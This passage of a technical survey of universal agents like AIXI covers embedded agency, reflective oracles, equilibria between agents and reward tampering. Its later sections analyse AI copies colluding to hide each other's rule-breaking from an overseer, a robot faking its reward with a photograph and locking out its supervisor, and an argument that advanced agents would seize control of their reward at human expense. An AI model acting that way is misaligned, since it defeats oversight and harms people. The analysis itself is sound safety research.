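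A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still deceive a reward-maximising agent infinitely often. Such an agent stops exploring in some worlds, so a program can predict its behaviour. The environment can then write a false history of the right length containing exactly the actions the agent would have taken. An agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward seems harder to deceive, because no program can keep predicting what it will do, though neither argument is a full proof.

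A deterministic agent can provably do worse than one that chooses at random. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment gives the agent the same memory after every unrewarded step. From step three on, the environment gives a reward of 1 only if the action differs from the one taken at step two. A deterministic agent with the same memory repeats the same action, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses at random is rewarded about half of the time.

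An agent that knows its memory may be false has to estimate how each possible world could have produced it, without knowing how much time has passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring suggest giving a memory state $m$ the probability

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the memory that world $q$ produces at step $t$, $w_q$ is the prior weight of that world, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discount weights $\gamma_t$. A world contributes its full prior weight if it produces $m$ at every step, and only a small part of that weight if it produces $m$ once. For an agent that acts, the calculation becomes circular, because the agent must work out what it chose in order to reconstruct its past, but those choices depended on what it expected to do later. Orseau and Ring avoid the circle by averaging over all possible action sequences.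 They suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

### When calculation itself has consequences

A dualistic agent can also fail without being damaged. The researcher Nate Soares illustrates this with two games. In one, two players receive 2 points each if both cooperate. The first player can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but must do a long calculation to find out how. The calculation heats the first player's hardware, and a cautious partner defects when it detects the heat, which gives both players 1 point.

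AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, calculates so much before every action that it always heats up and gets 1 point, while a trivial program that cooperates without calculating gets 2. The proof that AIXItl is optimal assumes that only the agent's outputs affect the world, so it does not cover this game.

In Soares's other game, a partner will trade cargo worth $100 for cargo worth $1 if it can read a binding commitment in the agent's memory registers. AIXItl controls only its output register, so it cannot write the commitment, however long it trains.

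Wyeth replies that such situations almost never arise, and that people would fail too if a deal required them to rearrange their own neurons. This is a fair answer to the trading game, but situations like the heat game are common. Every calculation takes time and energy, so a robot with a limited battery also has to consider how much its own thinking uses.

### What a theory of embedded agents would have to supply

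Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe what a theory would need to explain about an agent that is part of its world. Such an agent has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than its world, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same material as everything else. They derive four connected problems from these features.

The agent must compare actions even though its choice is itself a fact about the world. It must learn with models that fit inside it, so the true world is not among its hypotheses and many guarantees for Bayesian learning fail. If it builds a more intelligent successor, it must ensure that the successor keeps to the agent's goals. It must also prevent its own parts from pursuing different goals, including parts it creates by accident while searching for solutions.

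The problem of comparing actions arises even in a trivial choice between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar bill. Suppose an agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the 5. Calculating the expected value conditional on taking the 10 then requires dividing by the probability that it takes the 10, which is zero.

An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of what each choice would bring, takes the 5 if it proves that the 5 brings more, and otherwise takes the 10. If it proved the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", it would take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because an if-statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also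 prove the statement. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the 5.

AIXI avoids both difficulties because it treats its actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities. Each of its hypotheses predicts what would follow from every possible action, so AIXI's choices are well defined, but the boundary between agent and world that allows this also causes the anvil problem.

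### One prior over actions and percepts

The most direct way to remove this boundary is to let AIXI predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts and applies the universal prior to the whole string. A hypothesis $\nu_i$ is now a process that generates both. If $h$ is the history so far and the agent is considering action $a$, the weight of $\nu_i$ becomes

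$$w_i(h, a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(ha)}$$

In ordinary AIXI, only percepts affect a hypothesis's weight. Here actions do too, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action the agent is considering.

Suppose an agent can press a button and considers two worlds equally likely. Whatever the agent does, the poor world gives reward 0 and the rich world gives reward 1. The agent presses with probability 0.9 in the poor world and 0.1 in the rich one. When joint AIXI considers pressing, the poor world gets a weight of 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.1. When it considers not pressing, the expected reward is 0.9. It therefore does not press the button, although pressing makes no difference in either world. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action.

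Joint AIXI's rule is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The evidential rule can be useful when an agent deals with copies of itself. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents also predict their own actions, discuss a game in which two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting if the other's choice is fixed, but both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice cooperates. Universal priors encourage this reasoning because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

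Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns every hypothesis into an environment before mixing them, and updates the weights only on how well each one predicts percepts. In the button example, both worlds would keep a weight of 0.5.

### Failing to learn a world that copies the action

Dominance ensures that AIXI learns a world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward always equals the action. Joint AIXI lacks this guarantee because it would need a hypothesis that also predicts the actions, and these may follow no computable pattern.

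The failure comes from a result about pure prediction in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). The paper considers strings in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but the paper proves that for some of these strings, the universal prior's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. This holds for every reference machine, unlike the failures caused by a specially built prior.

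Wyeth and Hutter read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. They conclude that for some sequences of actions, the combined probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. For instance, if the probability of the correct percept repeatedly falls to 0.9, a hundred such steps reduce the combined probability to less than 0.00003.

Normalising the prior fixes this. At each step, normalisation removes the probability that the prior, as a semimeasure, reserves for the end of the string, and scales up the rest. Suppose the prior gives the correct bit a probability of 0.7, the wrong bit 0.001, and the end of the string 0.299. After normalisation, the correct bit has a probability of 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised prior eventually learns every such pattern that a program can calculate, whatever the other bits are.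 In the copying world, therefore, the original prior's probability for the wrong bit goes to zero, and its lasting error must come from the probability it reserves for the end of the string.

The proof relies on a program being able to check the pattern. A computer can then cut off any candidate program as soon as it prints a bit that breaks the pattern. The cut-off programs behave like programs that print one finite string and stop, and the combined share of the prior held by such programs tends to zero along any infinite string.

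Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. With a normalised prior, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that keeps sending percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Like AIXI's own guarantee, the result does not cover actions the agent never tries.

The negative result is also limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful sequences are necessarily incomputable, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, may never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter use the worst case because the agent's actions do not come from the distribution it uses to predict them, so the usual guarantees do not apply. It is still not known whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments, even without normalisation.

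A stronger repair uses reflective oracles, which also allow an agent's hypotheses to include agents like itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with such an oracle learns patterns that cover only some of the bits, even when the patterns involve randomness and the other bits are arbitrary. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts the pattern correctly and copies the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. In the copying world, the predictor and this hypothesis differ only on percepts. Dominance limits the predictor's total disadvantage to the hypothesis's length in bits times $\ln 2$. If the length is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct percept a probability below 0.9 at most 657 times. This argument does not work for the ordinary universal prior, because no program can approximate that prior's step-by-step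 predictions from below, so the copying hypothesis is not guaranteed to be in its class.

### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and remove the boundary entirely. They first place the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both, while a separate machine still runs the code. They then remove the separate machine, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's calculations. The agent is now just a region of the world whose contents at step $t$ are $\pi_t$. Its value is

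$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The function $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits that has the highest value.

AIXI's formula maximises at every step, but this one maximises only once, before the agent starts. After that, everything follows from the laws of the world. If a program drops an anvil on its own hardware, the program's value depends on what the broken hardware does next. The formula therefore selects programs that avoid fatal accidents, whether or not they represent death.

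Orseau and Ring give an example set in a grid of cells like the Game of Life. The agent begins as a small square of cells and scores 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, which may require the agent to detect and avoid these patterns. The agent's cells need not contain any description of the score.

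The programmers who write $\pi_1$ make the only real choice. They would need a good model of the world, $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that people lack one. An agent also runs into difficulties when it reasons about its future versions as ordinary parts of the world. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a study of this by Benja Fallenstein and Soares. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches can allow a self-modifying agent to put off an important task forever.

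Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their criticism is justified if the aim is to explain how an agent should think. The formula ranks finished programs by their results and does not specify how a program inside the world should learn or compare its options. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference in the same way, by leaving the winning program to handle it as well as its world allows.

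## Predicting agents as powerful as oneself

When two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that a computer can approximate from below, but AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing another AIXI is therefore, in general, not among those hypotheses. Dominance then doesn't apply, so AIXI's predictions may never become accurate.

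The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the missing condition a "grain of truth" in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in games that repeat forever, players who meet this condition and act optimally on their beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who give positive probability to every strategy in the class.

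### Why adding the missing strategy does not help

Small classes can meet the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect although both would gain from cooperating. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who believes its opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply that is also in the class.

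The condition fails when the class includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After a round in which both defected, a patient player could restore cooperation with tit-for-tat by cooperating first, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

Adding the new best reply to the class does not necessarily solve the problem, because the players' beliefs then cover one more strategy. This can change their best replies again, and the new replies may also lie outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that a solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the agents that reason about it.

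### The regress in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher gets a reward of 1 if they differ.

If the matcher and the mismatcher each try to predict the other by running its program, each program keeps running the other and neither finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

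Even with unlimited computing power, the players in matching pennies have no stable pair of definite choices. If the matcher is sure to show heads, the mismatcher will show tails. The matcher would then prefer tails, and the mismatcher would switch to heads. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. But a player who thinks heads is even slightly more likely to win will always show heads, so a solution has to make the two options exactly equal in value and also make the players choose between them with equal odds.

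### How a reflective oracle works

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether some program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability above $q$. $T$ may itself consult the oracle, and may even be the program that is asking. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above $q$, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below $q$, it answers no.
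- If the probability is exactly $q$, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule blocks the usual paradox of self-reference. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong either way. Answering yes 30 per cent of the time also fails, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is allowed to answer at random at that threshold, so its behaviour is consistent.

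A player can use the oracle to predict an opponent without running the opponent's program. The player asks the oracle whether the opponent shows heads with probability above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range in this way. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001.

The oracle also chooses between actions. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the values of two actions, each between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

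$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If $a$ is worth 0.7 and $b$ is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's random answer decides.

In a single round of matching pennies, this rule produces the equilibrium. If the matcher showed heads with probability 0.6, the mismatcher would value tails more and always show tails. The matcher would then always show tails as well, which contradicts the 0.6. Every probability except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. At 1/2, both players value heads and tails equally, and the oracle's random answers determine which side each player shows.

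The oracle also handles programs that sometimes run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without output. The oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It assigns the missing probability that makes a semimeasure sum to less than one, and the assignment is the same for every program that queries it.

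No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. Their algorithm answers the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$ and checks the answers against what the programs do within $k$ steps. If it cannot extend the answers consistently to the next question, it changes earlier ones, but it revises each answer only finitely often. A reflective oracle cannot decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because its random answers leave out too much information.

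### Which agents reach an equilibrium

Leike and colleagues define the class of all environments that programs with access to one reflective oracle can generate. It contains every computable environment, and environments containing Bayesian agents whose hypotheses come from the same class. A reflective version of AIXI can therefore give positive weight to a world that contains another reflective AIXI.

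A grain of truth is not enough for such agents to play well in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues show this with an example from repeated matching pennies, in which the matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round if it alone changed strategy, the matcher by always showing heads or the mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads. Dogmatic priors can keep both players from switching by making them expect reward 0 forever if they do.

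Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this because they keep exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that the probability that each such agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply approaches 1. The agents need not know the rules of the game at the start, or even that other players exist.

Wyeth and colleagues return to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. The 2016 paper claimed convergence for Bayesian players in this setting but did not construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. It also stated that all players must know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class, prove the result and show that this knowledge is unnecessary. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing almost evenly between heads and tails.

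| Players | What they know at the start | What Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal players | The game and one another's strategies | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, and programs with the oracle can play it |
| Bayesian players | A repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | Play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian players | Neither the game nor the other players | No general guarantee; some priors keep them far from equilibrium |
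| Thompson samplers | Neither the game nor the other players | Each is almost certainly close to its best reply in the long run |

Earlier proofs seemed to rule these theorems out. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered players whose payoffs include a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. The values of heads and tails are then almost never exactly equal, so rational players don't randomise. Each player either fails to predict the other or passes up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also fill the gaps left by non-halting programs in a way that makes the values exactly equal. This reply is sound within the theory, but it means the result relies on the oracle to create exact ties.

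Reaching an equilibrium is also a weak form of success. For example, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem about Thompson samplers can still hold even after they wreck their shared world while exploring.

### The assumption of a shared oracle

All of these agents consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify for real players.

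Agents that use different reflective oracles can fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle can predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. Each oracle is consistent if both drivers use it, but if each driver consults a different oracle, they crash. A shared oracle therefore solves the infinite regress partly by choosing one equilibrium for everybody in advance.

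Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also note that real reasoners have limited computing power, so any chain of mutual prediction must eventually stop, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But approximations to a limit-computable oracle are not guaranteed to be accurate at any particular moment, so the theorems do not show that two agents with separate approximations would agree.

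### Self-AIXI

The assumption is easier to accept when an agent only has to predict itself. Catt and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture, $\zeta$, over the policies it might be following. It chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t,a)$ is the expected reward if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI assumes that it will make the best possible choice at every later step. Self-AIXI predicts its later choices from its record.

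For example, suppose the left door gives a reward of 0.6, and the right door leads to a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. AIXI goes right if it knows which button is which. A new Self-AIXI may predict that it is equally likely to press either button, so it values the right door at 0.5 and goes left. If it enters the room, it compares the buttons and presses the good one. After enough visits, it expects to press the good button more than 60 per cent of the time, and from then on it goes right.

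Practical game-playing systems such as MuZero use a similar method. They search ahead, train a policy to predict the result of the search, and then use that policy to guide the next search. Meulemans and colleagues describe how the gains can add up once an agent's model of itself predicts choices made by planning $k$ steps ahead. Planning another $k$ steps with that model then has the effect of planning $2k$ steps.

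Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually behaves as well as AIXI, but only if $\zeta$ includes the policy Self-AIXI follows. They did not construct a class of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues and, independently, Meulemans and colleagues constructed such a class using a reflective oracle.

The convergence proof also needs a condition called "reasonable off-policy". According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. The example with the doors suggests why the condition matters, since an agent that always goes left may never see what it would do in the room. The variant that Kim and Lee proved to be near-optimal occasionally acts at random, so it sometimes enters the room.

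### A choice as evidence about similar agents

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose agents with a single set of beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. These agents' own actions therefore change what they expect from everything else, including other agents, as they do for joint AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because agents often resemble one another. Several AI systems may be copies of the same base model, and systems with different origins may arrive at the same solution to a common problem. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

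| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let $\beta$ be the probability that the other player is an exact copy, and let $c$ be the probability that an unrelated player cooperates. A copy does whatever the agent does. The expected reward for cooperating is $2\beta + 2(1-\beta)c$, and for defecting it is $\beta + (1-\beta)(1+2c)$. Subtracting the two gives

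$$2\beta - 1$$

so the agent cooperates if it thinks it more likely than not that it faces a copy.

Two copies can learn to cooperate without anyone telling them that they are copies. In the example, each agent cares only about the current round. Suppose both start with $\beta = 0.1$, or odds of 1 to 9 that the other is a copy, and therefore defect. The copy hypothesis predicts that their moves will match. If an unrelated player would make the same move with probability 1/2, each match doubles the odds. After four rounds the odds are 16 to 9, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. An agent that made the same inference about an unrelated player who always defects would lose one point in the fifth round, discover its mistake and go back to defecting.

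Whether two copies cooperate depends on the prior. If strategies that always defect held half the prior weight among unrelated players, matching defections would be weak evidence that the players are copies. The odds that they are copies would never rise above 2 to 9, and the two copies would defect forever. Universal priors make cooperation more likely because two copies take about half as many bits to describe as two different agents of similar complexity.

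Meulemans and colleagues define a new equilibrium for such cases, the subjective embedded equilibrium. In it, each agent's policy is the best reply to its beliefs about a universe that includes itself, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can satisfy this definition, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. They prove that agents with a grain of truth approach such an equilibrium in repeated games. To supply the grain of truth, they extend the reflective-oracle construction and introduce an alternative, a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

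The theorem is compatible with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because either can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. It also allows agents to be wrong about the actions they avoid. Two unrelated agents could cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that if it defected, the other would too. A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, requires all agents to use the same account, supplied from outside the game, of how the others' behaviour would differ if one of them acted differently.

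### Cooperation between agents and human oversight

Meulemans and colleagues present cooperation as a benefit, and mention AI systems that could represent people in negotiations. If two such systems can avoid a damaging conflict by recognising that they reason alike, the people they represent gain too. But the equilibria depend only on the players' rewards, so a human overseer who is not a player matters only insofar as the overseer's actions affect those rewards.

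Cooperation between agents can harm their overseer. In the original story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, but the prosecutor wants them to betray each other. A company that uses one copy of an AI system to check another is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose both copies have broken a rule, and each can report the other or stay silent, with the same rewards as in the table. Both report, as the company wants, if they treat each other's choices as independent, but both stay silent if each thinks the other is probably its copy.

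An agent that is certain it faces a copy never expects to be the only one to report, so offering more for a lone report would not change its behaviour. The company would have to make mutual reporting worth more than mutual silence, for example by raising the reward for mutual reporting from 1 to 2.5. It could also use a checker from a different developer, so that each system has less reason to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. This would work less well if the two systems had independently arrived at the same way of reasoning.

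## Control of the reward signal

An overseer can guide an agent with rewards only while the overseer controls them. AIXI's formula sums the rewards in the agent's percepts regardless of what produced them, so an agent that can reach the reward signal may get more reward by controlling it than by doing its task. Researchers call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains to increase their "reward" directly.

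### Two explanations for the same rewards

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen describes a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

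The agent can explain its rewards with the outcome hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box, or the signal hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses assign the same probability to every reward, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the program for the signal hypothesis is 10 bits longer, the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1 and are the same after a million rewards.

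The agent could tell the hypotheses apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would get a reward of 1 whatever the box displayed, which would refute the outcome hypothesis. No experiment can refute the other hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that when people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that they wanted the reward itself to be sent, and that no observation can refute this.

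Trainers could cover the camera and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. But this record also fits a slightly longer version of the signal hypothesis, in which the reward equals the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Cohen thinks designers might be able to stop the agent from considering the signal hypothesis by adding enough such complications, but he treats this as an open research question.

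### When the agent tests the signal

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.8 per step by cleaning a room in view of a camera. It could instead hold a photograph of a spotless room in front of the lens. The photograph would earn 1 per step if the reward depends on the camera image (the signal hypothesis) and 0 if it depends on the actual state of the room (the outcome hypothesis).

Let $p$ be the probability of the signal hypothesis and $m$ the number of steps left. The robot earns $0.8m$ if it never tries the photograph. If it tries the photograph once and then does whatever works better, it expects to earn

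$$p\,m + (1-p)\cdot 0.8\,(m-1)$$

This is more than $0.8m$ if $p$ is greater than $4/(m+4)$. With one step left, the robot tries the photograph only if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 80 per cent. With 100 steps left, 3.8 per cent is enough, and with 1,000 steps, 0.4 per cent. At odds of 1,024 to 1 against the signal hypothesis, the robot tries the photograph only if it has more than 4,096 steps left. Each extra bit in the hypothesis doubles the number of steps needed, so a robot with enough steps left will try the photograph even if the signal hypothesis starts with a low probability.

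Once the robot knows that the photograph works, its supervisor becomes an obstacle. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, and at each step the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the photograph and switching the robot off for good. The robot would earn a total reward of about 10 from the photograph and 800 from cleaning, so it cleans. But if it could lock the supervisor out by spending 50 steps without reward, it would then earn 950 from the photograph. Until it finds a way to do this, it behaves like a robot that wants the room clean.

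### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied whether agents with other goals would avoid this problem. They divided the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every observation must pass through before reaching the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the next observation. The box's initial program leaves observations unchanged.

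Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward | Yes | The box can set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from observations | Yes | The box can produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions | Yes | The box can produce observations that are easy to predict |
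| Knowledge-seeking | Prior weight of the environments it rules out | Not consistently | Output from its own program teaches it little about the inner environment |

For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau calculate a probability that is high enough to guarantee that it uses the box. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent expects without it. Using the box is worth more than $P$, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

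$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.8, a probability of about 83 per cent is enough. The actual threshold can be much lower, as in the robot example, where the agent could try the photograph and go back to cleaning if that failed.

Each step of delay halves the value that the goal-seeking agent places on reaching its goal. If faking success takes 3 observations and achieving it takes 10 actions, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8 per cent.

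The reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see what is happening in the world and respond. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent is therefore better able to protect its control of the signal.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument is informal and covers only an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Avoiding the delusion box does not make the agent useful or safe, because the agent still has no reason to clean a room or avoid an experiment that harms people.

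Some knowledge-seeking agents can also get stuck on random noise. Aslanides (2016) tested several agents in AIXIjs, software that runs small versions of universal agents in a web browser. Two that sought unpredictable percepts stopped exploring when they found a source of noise. A third, which sought the percepts that would change its beliefs most, explored normally.

### A demonstration in software

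AIXIjs also includes a wireheading demonstration. A Bayesian agent that plans six steps ahead searches a grid for a reward dispenser. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number JavaScript can handle safely.

At first the agent explores normally. Once it is within six steps of the tile, it stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight there. Afterwards it no longer does anything useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward.

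The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stepped on it, so its model must already predict what the tile does. The demonstration therefore shows that a planner will use such an opportunity if its model includes it, but not that an agent would discover the opportunity on its own. The agent is harmless after it succeeds only because nothing in the grid can take the reward away. In the cleaning example, a supervisor could, so the robot had a reason to lock the supervisor out.

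### The argument for intervention, assumption by assumption

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would intervene in how its reward is provided, with catastrophic results for people. The argument relies on six assumptions.

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It therefore considers both the outcome hypothesis and the signal hypothesis. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* supports this by noting that people can easily see how such exploits would increase reward, so an advanced learning system could see it too.
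2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If a cheap test could greatly increase its future reward, it carries out the test.
3. The agent does not start with a strong bias against the signal hypothesis.
4. Testing which hypothesis is true costs little, for example because the agent only has to hold up a sheet of paper.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably bring it about. Taking lasting control of the reward is one such achievement.
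6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. People who try to switch the agent off would therefore lose.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the signal hypothesis and acts on it, and the last two imply that it succeeds. The agent would not stop when its reward reached the maximum, because a comet or a human rival could still interrupt the reward. In the interview, Cohen says it would keep using resources even if doing so only cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in 10 million. According to a University of Oxford summary, the agent would therefore outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

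AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and values information by how much it raises expected reward. The first is more controversial for trained agents, because some researchers deny that such agents pursue reward at all. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

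For universal agents, the third and fourth assumptions are the most open to dispute. The third depends on the agent's situation, and Cohen accepts that it would probably fail for a program that only plays chess. "Winning brings reward" is a short hypothesis in a world that consists of a chessboard, but the signal hypothesis would need to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game and records the winner. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work needs few extra bits for the signal hypothesis.

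Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on what the agent loses by testing. In the cleaning example, a failed test loses the agent one reward of 0.8. If the agent believed that a failed test would end all its future rewards, it would try the photograph only if it thought success was much more likely. The results on dogmatic priors show that AIXI can hold such a belief forever. Whether a universal agent tampers therefore depends partly on its reference machine and can't be determined from the definition alone.

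The fifth assumption leaves open the possibility that designers could find an argument that rules out control of the reward. The sixth follows almost directly from the meaning of "sufficiently advanced". The paper does not estimate when an agent would become that advanced.

### Where the reward comes from

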